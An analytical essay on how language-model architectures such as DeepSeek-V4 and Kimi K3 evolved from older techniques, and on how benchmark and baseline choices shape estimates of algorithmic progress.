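X holds the four streams, and F is a block such as attention. A blends the streams into one input for F, C writes F's output back to all four, and B mixes the streams with each other. With a single stream and A = B = C = 1, the formula becomes x′ = x + F(x), which is the plain residual connection of 2015. Before that, most deep networks used x′ = F(x).

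The newest version of the residual connection depends on the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, published in 1967. DeepSeek uses it to make each row and column of the mixing matrix B sum to one, by rescaling the columns and rows in turn (20 times in V4). When such matrices are multiplied together, the rows and columns of the product also sum to one, so the mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers there are.

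According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3's alternative adds about 4 percent to the cost of training the model and 2 percent to the cost of running it.

### Normalization

Layer normalization (2016) and RMSNorm (2019) both rescale the numbers in a single token's vector:

Layer normalization: (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

RMSNorm: x / √(mean of x²)

In both, the model then multiplies each number by a learned factor. V4 uses RMSNorm, including for a form of QK-norm inside attention.

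Batch normalization contributes to Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 only indirectly, because layer normalization began as an alternative to it, though lists of old techniques that survive in language models sometimes include it. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it for image models in 2015. Like layer normalization, it subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation, but it calculates them across all the examples in a training batch. This is awkward for text, because passages differ in length and models generate output one token at a time. GPT-2 already used layer normalization instead. Barnett's catalogue of techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 includes RMSNorm and no other form of normalization, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* describes RMSNorm in Kimi K3.

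### Attention and its memory

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 as part of a recurrent translation model. In its present form, attention compares a token's query with earlier tokens' keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier token's value. The 2017 Transformer does this several times in parallel, with separate keys and values for each head. The model stores these keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

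This store, called the KV cache, becomes very large for long texts. V4-Pro has 128 heads. If each head had its own key and value, with 128 numbers in each, the model would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. At two bytes per number, a million-token text would take up about 4 terabytes across all 61 layers.

Developers have cut this cost in several steps:

- Multi-query attention (2019) gives all heads the same key and value, which would reduce the 4 terabytes to about 31 gigabytes but can reduce quality.
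- Grouped-query attention (2023) is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a key and value. With eight groups, the cache would take up about 250 gigabytes. Llama 3 uses this method.
- Latent attention (2024), which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, stores a short compressed vector from which the model can recover keys and values for every head. The Chinese developer of the GLM models has since adopted it. *GLM-5* (2026) shows that GLM-4.5 had eight shared sets of keys and values, which GLM-5 replaces with a compressed vector of 512 numbers.

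V4 returns to the 2019 idea and extends it. All 128 heads share one vector of 512 numbers, which acts as both key and value, and each stored vector covers several tokens. In about half the layers, each vector covers four tokens, and a small scoring network selects the 1,024 most relevant vectors for each query. In the other layers, each vector covers 128 tokens, and the model attends to all of them. Every layer also keeps the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek puts the resulting cache at about 2 percent of the size it would be with eight-group attention. At that ratio, the cache in this example would be roughly 5 gigabytes.

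The smaller *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) followed V4 within months. The part of its cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model.

Moonshot has moved further from the original design with its Kimi K3 models. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Kimi Delta Attention replaces ordinary attention with a running memory, somewhat like that of a recurrent network. The other 24 layers use latent attention over the whole text. Raschka notes that in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, these 24 layers instead select up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. Unlike the 2017 Transformer, K3.1 Pro's text model therefore has no layer that compares each token directly with every earlier one.

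### Word order

Attention by itself treats earlier tokens as an unordered set, so the model needs another way to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The 2017 Transformer added a pattern of sine waves to each token's vector, and GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each position. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced rotary position signals, which instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. When the model compares a query at position i with a key at position j, the result depends on the distance i − j.

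V4 rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and stored vector. Because a stored vector also acts as a value, the rotation leaves traces of absolute positions in the output, which DeepSeek removes by rotating the output backward by the query's position.

Kimi K3 has no position signals, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model without them. K3's delta-attention layers process tokens in sequence, which can give the model information about their order. Rotary position signals clearly helped the small Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a technique that helps one design can be unnecessary in another.

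### Gates and experts

The feed-forward block of the original Transformer multiplied each vector by a matrix, set any negative numbers to zero and multiplied by another matrix. GPT-2 used a smoother function called GeLU in place of the cutoff at zero. SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 as a variant of a gate from 2016, makes two projections of the vector, g and u, and uses one to control the other:

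SwiGLU: g·σ(g)·u

Here σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. V4 uses SwiGLU but restricts u to between −10 and 10 and caps g at 10, because unusually large values were destabilizing training. Kimi K3 has a similar safeguard built into its formula, which *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives as

SiTU: [4·tanh(g/4)·σ(g)]·[25·tanh(u/25)]

For values near zero, tanh(z) is close to z, so SiTU behaves almost exactly like SwiGLU. For large values, the first bracket levels off at 4 and the second at 25. Both developers kept the 2020 gate and limited its range. SwiGLU slows down DeepSeek's chips, so DeepSeek would like to replace it with a function that needs no exponentials or division.

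V4 uses these gated blocks as the experts in a mixture-of-experts design. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed the general idea in 1991, but its present form comes largely from DeepSeekMoE (2024), which uses many small experts plus a shared one that processes every token.

| Model | Experts to choose from | Chosen per token | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 160 | 8 | 5.0% |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
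| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |

In most layers of DeepSeek-V4, a learned router chooses the experts. The first three layers instead use a fixed rule from 2021 that assigns experts based only on the token's identity. In V3, ordinary feed-forward blocks were used in place of these layers.

DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in the loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. When the loss jumps, the training system rewinds slightly and temporarily chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This routing method adds about 20 percent to training time while it is active.

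### Output and distillation

V4's final layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, an extra module also learns to predict the token after that. DeepSeek cites work from 2020 and 2024 for this technique and uses V3's version unchanged.

An early form of distillation dates from 2006, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized the method in 2015. In their version, the small model learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible answers, which carry more information than the single correct answer. DeepSeek used distillation to combine more than ten specialist models into V4. The student writes its own responses, and for each token DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities with those of the relevant specialists:

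Distillation loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist. Training the student on its own text lets it learn from its own mistakes. This stage replaced the V3.2 stage in which a single model learned all the fields together by reinforcement learning.

### Being in the recipe and making a difference

The table lists each part's age and the best evidence that it helps. Most of the figures come from comparing the part with an alternative in a much smaller model.

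| Part | First published | Form in V4-Pro | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair tokenizer | 2015 | V3's tokenizer, slightly extended | About 1.6x for better tokenizers in general, cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Residual connection | 2015 | Four mixed streams | 1.30x over the plain connection, from Qin and colleagues |
| Normalization within a token's vector | 2016 | RMSNorm (2019) | 1.09x over layer normalization, from Gundlach and colleagues |
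| Attention | 2014 | Shared, compressed keys and values | 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, at a million tokens |
| Rotary positions | 2021 | Applied to 64 of 512 numbers | 1.44x over sine-wave signals, from Gundlach and colleagues |
| Gated activation | 2016 | SwiGLU (2020) with limits | 1.17x over GeLU, from Gundlach and colleagues |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 6 of 384 experts, plus a shared one | About 7x over a dense model, from Tian and colleagues |
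| Distillation | 2006 | More than ten specialist teachers | DeepSeek chose it over joint reinforcement learning |

The evidence is strongest for mixture of experts, because the gain is large and Tian and colleagues trained both models on a trillion tokens. The figures for normalization, positions and activation come from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and V4-Pro has over 400,000 times as many. These figures may not apply to V4-Pro, especially since Kimi K3 does not use rotary signals.

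Small tests can also miss real benefits. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes 64 training runs with models of 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, differences between carefully tuned architectures could almost disappear, but they became measurable with 1 to 2 trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, a small component that mixes information between neighboring tokens reduced the training text needed for a given MMLU score by about 30 percent. The component is Allen-Zhu's own, so independent tests would be useful. Still, a small experiment that finds no benefit is not enough to show that developers keep an architectural component only out of habit.

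After making big changes to attention in V4, DeepSeek kept many parts that had already passed preliminary tests "to minimize risk". It acknowledged that this made the design complicated and said it would try to reduce it to its essentials. Limiting SwiGLU and using older parameters for routing both prevented failures in training, but DeepSeek says it doesn't yet understand why they work. DeepSeek also scales the updates from the newer Muon optimizer so that it can reuse the learning rates from AdamW.

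The design of V4.1-Flash suggests which parts DeepSeek considered dispensable. DeepSeek removed the layers that compress 128 tokens into one vector, left the extra prediction module out of the main pretraining run, and no longer began training with full attention. It kept the small experts, the attention to recent tokens, a revised form of the four streams, and the distillation method. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters.

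So none of the removed parts was essential for reaching that level. Keeping them may still have helped V4, because DeepSeek also changed the training text and added new components that could have compensated for their removal. Most company reports also make it hard to separate the effects of individual changes. For example, Moonshot says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but this figure combines changes to architecture, training and data.

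### A wider count

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counted techniques across more models. He went through the reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on, and listed 36 pretraining techniques that developers had used. For each technique, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper.

| Category | Techniques | Examples |
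|---|---|---|
| Scaling training | 9 | Ways to split a model or its training across many chips |
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, latent attention |
| Efficiencies | 7 | FlashAttention, 8-bit arithmetic |
| Training | 6 | AdamW, predicting several tokens |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Byte-pair encoding, removal of duplicate lines |
| Scaling laws | 2 | The Chinchilla correction |

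Ten of the 36 techniques date from before 2020. Thirteen of the 36 are faster or more memory-efficient ways to do the same mathematics. The compute-equivalent gain does not include that benefit.

Nine techniques took negligible compute to develop. The other 27 took a median of about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it took to train V4-Pro. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. About half of the 36 techniques took less compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train.

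Among techniques that took more than negligible compute, though, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). All seven techniques that took more than 10^23 FLOP date from 2022 or later. Part of this trend may reflect how he dates ideas. For example, he includes DeepSeekMoE, at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but not the 2017 paper that brought mixture of experts to language models. Some of the high-compute entries are therefore refinements of ideas that began in much smaller experiments. The catalogue also omits the residual connection.

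The totals also leave out failed experiments, unpublished early trials and most later tests at larger scale. If many ideas fail to carry over to larger models, as Douglas reported, those missing experiments could make up much of the true total. The catalogue also records only that a technique was present, so SwiGLU and the Transformer each count as one.

### What open models can't reveal

These examples are all models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full recipes for their leading models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that turns input text into output text and may involve more than one language model. Outside researchers can't tell which form of normalization such a system uses, and they can't remove it and retrain the system.

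Open models are a reasonable proxy for closed ones, since techniques move in both directions. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's published work for the limits on SwiGLU and for a trick that lets an attention head ignore all the earlier text. But Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can say whether those models are ahead because of newer algorithms, better data or more compute.

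Open weights reveal a model's architecture but not how its developers prepared the training text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) uses 24 criteria to score how much developers disclose about pretraining. GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT, two open models from 2022 and 2023, scored 16 and 18.

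## Why techniques drop out, and why some return

Current models leave out some techniques that developers once considered essential. GPT-2 used dropout, for example, but Meta's 2023 report on its first Llama model doesn't mention it. A technique can fall out of use because the problem it solved has gone away, because another technique improves more with added compute, or because the chips have changed. Some of these techniques have since come back, so a technique that current models leave out may still contribute later.

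### Dropout and text that models read once

At each training step, dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside a network to zero and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. The network can't rely on any single feature, which makes it harder to memorize its training examples. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012 and set half of the numbers to zero. By 2019, GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, used dropout on only a tenth.

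Memorization does the most damage when a model trains on the same examples many times. A language model trained on trillions of tokens sees most of them once, so memorizing a page doesn't help it predict the next one. Dropout still adds noise to every training step, but there is little memorization left for it to prevent.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, using BERT and two GPT-style models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training, which had helped in earlier research, was also worse than not using it.

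Liu and colleagues still used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT for question answering, because at that stage the model sees each example more than once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already tied dropout to repetition, suggesting a rate of zero for the first pass through the data and a higher rate for each later pass.

### When text runs short

Developers may soon have to repeat much more of their training text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3 percent while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To simulate a shortage, they trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens.

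They began with a standard recipe that includes a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step and, like dropout, discourages memorization. With this recipe, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data. When they also tuned weight decay, loss fell with every increase in model size. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting.

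Ensembling, another old technique, helped further. The team trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the team predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The team estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these methods. That estimate measures a saving in data and assumes unlimited compute, so it can't be compared with the compute-equivalent gains in earlier sections. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but the team distilled eight models into one and kept 83 percent of the improvement.

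Dropout becomes useful again when a model trains on the same data many times. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens.

| Training method | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Standard next-token prediction | 46.83 |
| Diffusion language model | 48.08 |
| Standard, with weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 |
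| Standard, with dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward blocks | 51.30 |

The effect of dropout depended on its placement. Dropout in the attention blocks kept the loss on held-out text from rising but barely improved test scores. The standard model's held-out loss began to rise after about 28 passes, and its test scores later fell, so part of the gap in the table may come from training that model past its best point.

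A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly removed tokens, so it sees a different version of a passage each time it trains on it. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to an ordinary model helped when text was scarce but couldn't close the gap to a diffusion model. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, however, ordinary models with dropout or strong weight decay beat diffusion models, so the ranking seems to depend on the setup. Diffusion's value also depends on the supply of text. When a model sees each text only once, diffusion may need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary training, according to research cited in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025).

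These remedies can also interfere with each other. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens. Its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing 15 percent of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead lowered it to 3.870. Using both gave 3.995, barely better than using neither, probably because the random tokens corrupted the context the model needed to predict further ahead. The best result, 3.805, came from combining prediction further ahead with replacing only 5 percent of the tokens and reading half of the passages backward.

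Stronger weight decay might have provided some of that improvement by reducing the overfitting before any of the other changes were made. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, whereas Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 was best for a model of the same size trained on more text.

### Where strong regularization starts to pay

Dropout, weight decay and the other methods that limit memorization are forms of regularization. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimated when a strong dose becomes worthwhile. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty for repetition to the usual scaling law. Its simplest version is

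Penalty = P·R·N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. P measures how badly a given training method overfits. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent, but it increased the loss at every compute budget when the models trained on their text only once.

Strong weight decay therefore performs worse than the standard setting at small compute budgets and better at large ones if the amount of text stays fixed. The fitted law predicted a crossover at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP with 250 million unique tokens and about 10^19 FLOP with 500 million. When the team trained models to check, the two settings performed about equally well near the predicted crossovers. At 10^19 FLOP with 250 million tokens, the loss was 3.01 with strong weight decay and 3.14 with the standard setting.

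The compute-equivalent gain of strong weight decay thus depends on the supply of text as well as on compute. A developer who tested it in a single pass over the training text would be right to reject it, but might need it years later even if no one had improved it.

To see how close frontier models are to that point, suppose DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro only on text that passes the strict DCLM-Baseline filter, and so repeated it almost nine times. R·N/U would then be about 0.1 if N counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, or 3.2 if it counts all of them. It was 7 for the model that Lovelace and colleagues trained near the 250-million-token crossover. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, so we can't tell from their results which count is right. On either count, the pressure to memorize would be lower than in their experiment, though not much lower if N counts all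 the parameters.

Strong regularization could return sooner for small, valuable datasets that developers want to train on many times. In Kim and colleagues' tests of continued training on math text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion.

### The LSTM's decline and the return of recurrence

The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, didn't lose its purpose as dropout did. Developers still needed a way for a model to use earlier words, but the Transformer did this better, and its advantage grew with compute. An LSTM updates its memory at each token:

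c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·z_t

Here c is the memory, a vector of stored numbers, and z is new information. The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i controls how much of the new information to add.

An LSTM's gates depend on the network's output for the previous token, so a chip has to process a training passage one token at a time. With a Transformer, it can process all the tokens at once. This difference mattered more as developers moved to chips that do thousands of operations in parallel, because an LSTM left much of their capacity idle.

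Hochreiter and his colleagues published a successor called xLSTM in 2024. In the version that they scaled up to 7 billion parameters, the memory is a matrix M, and the update is

M_t = f_t·M_(t−1) + i_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

The two gates come from the LSTM, and the key k and value v play much the same role as in attention. To look something up, the model multiplies the memory M by a query. The gates depend on the current token and no longer on the previous output, so a chip can process many tokens in parallel during training. When the model generates text, the memory stays the same size however much the model has read, unlike a Transformer's KV cache.

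Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, for *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). The xLSTM models reached a lower loss than the Transformers at every compute budget they compared. Their largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 850,000 times as much as the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so this comparison needs far less extrapolation to reach the scale of real models.

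Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lead to its lower compute use, which lets a developer train a larger model on the same budget. Comparing every token with every earlier one takes computation that grows with the square of the passage length, while updating a memory takes computation that grows only in proportion to it. When the researchers plotted the best model for each compute budget, the two architectures fell close to a single line, with models of the same size reaching about the same loss. The xLSTM models were ahead because they had more parameters at the same budget.

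If so, the advantage should be larger with longer passages. Beck and colleagues used passages of 8,192 tokens in their main runs, and also tried 2,048 and 16,384. They found that the best Transformer size shrank as passages got longer, while the best xLSTM size hardly changed.

The results suggest that the LSTM's poor scaling came from its particular design rather than from recurrence in general, but they don't show that xLSTM would beat a frontier Transformer. The study's Transformers followed the 2023 design of Llama 2, with ordinary attention and no mixture of experts, and developers have since made attention much more efficient. A model with a good average loss can also have weaknesses, such as trouble recalling an exact phrase from thousands of tokens earlier. Several of the researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM.

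Some large models now combine recurrence with attention. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer from 2024, uses a different rule for writing to memory. Suppose the model stores a new value v under a key k of length one and then looks up the same key. It gets back

α·(1 − β)·(old value) + β·v

Here α acts as the LSTM's forget gate, and β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. When β = 1, the new value replaces it completely. Under xLSTM's rule, the model would get a mixture of the two until the old value faded. The correction step comes from the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, before the LSTM existed.

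Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and attention in the rest. Kimi Delta Attention, the running memory in most of Kimi K3's layers, refines Gated DeltaNet by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates. The remaining layers still need attention because a fixed-size memory eventually has to overwrite something, while a KV cache keeps an entry for every token.

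The mixture makes K3's cache about 74 percent smaller than it would be if every layer had a cache that grows with the text, since only 24 of the 93 layers do. In 2025, Moonshot compared an earlier model of this type, Kimi Linear, with a model trained the same way that used attention in every layer. It reported better test scores for Kimi Linear and up to six times the generation speed with a million tokens of context. The comparison used a model with 3 billion active parameters, and Moonshot was testing its own design.

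### FlashAttention and the ceiling on speed

Recurrence could return partly because researchers found ways to run it efficiently on modern chips. Much of that work is writing kernels, small programs that control how a chip does one calculation. A kernel can lose much of its value when the next chip arrives, even if the calculation stays the same.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known example. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, attention compares up to 67 million pairs of tokens in each head. Ordinary code writes the resulting scores to the chip's main memory and reads them back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention splits the scores into blocks that fit in a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. It keeps running totals, so it never has to store all the scores at once.

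The best way to divide and schedule this work depends on the chip. FlashAttention-2 (2023) reached up to 73 percent of peak speed on Nvidia's A100 but only 35 percent on the newer H100, according to its developers. It still gave the right answers on the H100. FlashAttention-3 (2024) used the H100's ability to move data and do arithmetic at the same time, and reached up to 75 percent. Other chips need their own kernels, and *FlyWheel* (2026) presents a set for the TPU, Google's AI chip.

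Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such work has a ceiling and that engineers must keep redoing it. He compares them to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. On a fixed chip with a fixed training setup, he thinks such work might make a careless first version 20 times as fast, and that another threefold gain might be available even months later. But the gains can't compound forever, because a chip has a peak speed and no number can take up less than one bit.

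The FlashAttention figures fit both parts of his argument. Rewriting the code for the H100 roughly doubled the speed of attention, but further engineering could raise it by only about another third. Whole training runs have more room to improve. Llama 4 trained at 39 percent of peak speed, so perfect engineering could have made the run at most 2.6 times as fast. Algorithms that improved by 2.8x a year would gain that much in less than a year.

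The commenter who collected such figures under Byrnes's post also listed 30 percent for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019 and 55 percent for MegaScale on about 12,000 chips in 2024. That is less than a twofold improvement in five years, but coordinating 12,000 chips is far harder than using one, and the percentages don't reflect most of that effort.

A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of the work. If attention takes a share p of training time and a kernel makes it three times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

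1/(1 − p + p/3)

If attention takes 30% of training time and a kernel makes it three times as fast, training as a whole runs 1.25x as fast. Sanderson and colleagues got a 1.5x speedup from FlashAttention. If the kernel made attention three times as fast in their case, attention must have taken about half of the original training time. Attention's share grows with the length of the text, so the same kernel speeds up training more as developers train on longer texts.

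The ceiling applies to a given calculation on a given chip, and developers can change either one. New chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, which raises the ceiling, though that gain is partly due to the hardware. Attention methods like DeepSeek-V4's avoid much of the calculation. Byrnes's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that kernel work could explain a thousandfold efficiency gain, but it doesn't limit the gains from architectures that need less arithmetic. The argument also doesn't show that the 2022 idea is obsolete, since later versions of FlashAttention still process attention in blocks.

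### What "obsolete" usually means

Most older techniques that have disappeared from current language models still have descendants in them. RMSNorm replaced layer normalization, rotary position embeddings replaced sinusoidal ones in most models, and newer FlashAttention kernels replaced older ones. The LSTM also has descendants in current models, though for several years they were hard to find among the leading ones. Restoring the original version of a technique would usually make a model worse or slower, but developers still use much of the idea behind it.

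Dropout and very strong weight decay are different, because developers can bring them back unchanged. They add nothing to a model trained on its text only once, and an ablation would correctly show a gain below 1x. That result would no longer be reliable if the developer later had to repeat the same text many times.

Famous techniques that have become useless under all conditions are harder to find, partly because a technique has to work somewhere before it becomes famous, and most of the failures Douglas described never reached a published recipe.

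## How the choice of benchmark and baseline changes the answer

Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same recipe but a larger compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year if the reference algorithm is an LSTM. If the reference is a dense Transformer, efficiency doesn't rise, because every model has the same twofold advantage over it.

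The two results are compatible because the gain over the LSTM is a product of two factors:

gain over LSTM = (gain of dense Transformer over LSTM) × (gain of mixture of experts over dense Transformer)

The second factor stays at 2, so all the growth comes from the first. With the scaling exponents fitted earlier, 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, the first factor grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's training compute. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, this factor grows about 73 percent a year, or 59 percent with the older Transformer recipe's exponent of 0.089.

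A third possible baseline is a Transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule. Measured against it, progress is close to zero at small compute budgets and speeds up as budgets grow, because the Chinchilla correction helps only in large runs.

A claim that an old gain persists is incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative to the Transformer is a 2012 LSTM, the Transformer's contribution is very large and still growing. If the alternative is xLSTM, the contribution may be slightly negative, since Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every budget they compared.

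The zero in the example also depends on the assumption that the gain from mixture of experts stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 2x, but in the formula from Tian and colleagues it rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain over a dense Transformer would rise by about 15 percent a year, even without a new idea.

The compute budget used for the comparison matters as much as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 20x gain for small budgets, less than the 32x they attribute to a decade of improvement in chips. Their figure for 2023 budgets is 3,360x, about a hundred times the gain from chips.

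### Matching an old accuracy or loss

One of the best-known measurements uses AlexNet, a neural network that won a major image-classification contest by a wide margin in 2012 and helped make neural networks the standard method for image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. This appears to be the source of the 1.68x a year that Amodei cites from his team's work.

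This study holds the performance target fixed, and the networks all learned from the same collection of labeled photographs, so better data can't explain much of the gain. But with a fixed target, the training runs being compared get smaller as algorithms improve. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 1/44 of the original compute, while developers were training their best networks with far more compute than AlexNet used. The study would therefore largely miss advances that help only in large runs, and it would overstate the value of advances that help less as runs grow.

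Language researchers had similar fixed benchmarks in Penn Treebank, about a million words of newspaper text, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The score is the model's loss on a held-out part of the text, and it is harder to compare across years than image accuracy.

Differences between tokenizers can distort comparisons of loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 600. If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 3.0 and 2.4, so the second looks much better. Dividing by characters gives 0.6 for both. The usual version of Penn Treebank complicates comparisons further because it replaces rare words with a placeholder that rarely appears in the ordinary web pages some models are trained on.

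Distortions like these grow when researchers convert loss into compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, a 5 percent error in reducible loss becomes an error of about 70 percent in the compute-equivalent gain.

Differences in training text also distort the comparison. Early models were trained on the benchmark's own training portion, which resembles the test text. Later models were trained on web pages, which differ in style from the 1980s newspaper articles used for testing, and this makes newer methods look worse than they are. But the web pages may also include copies of the Wikipedia articles used for testing, which would make newer methods look better than they are. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text because of this overlap. The 2024 statistical study relied on these benchmarks, so its time trend contains both effects.

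A small benchmark also affects which techniques look valuable. Researchers trained models on Penn Treebank for many passes, so dropout looked very useful there, even though it hurts performance when a model trains on web text for only one pass.

### Combined capability scores

A benchmark that is hard enough for a 2026 model is useless for a 2019 model, which would score close to zero on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumes that

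score = σ(s·(capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and s describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, even for models with no benchmark in common.

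The researchers then relate capability to training compute:

capability = k·log(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. They then held k fixed, calculated b for each leading model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential converts this rise into a compute saving. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, developers needed about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability.

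Only three families had enough data, with four models in each, and the result depends heavily on which of them supplies k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x |
| The three families, averaged | 0.168 | 6x |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7x |

A smaller k means compute adds less capability, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The last row, by contrast, probably understates the contribution of algorithms, because larger models also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

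If k is held fixed, an old advance that becomes more valuable with scale looks like a series of new ones. Suppose a single invention raised k from 0.16 to 0.18, and developers then only increased their compute, by 4.1 times a year. Their models' capability would rise faster than a slope of 0.16 predicts. An analyst who kept k at 0.16 would attribute the difference to b, which would rise by 0.02 × ln 4.1, or about 0.028, a year. That converts to a 19 percent annual gain from better algorithms, although nobody had changed the algorithms since the invention. The method therefore can't be used to distinguish new gains that accumulate from a few old gains that grow.

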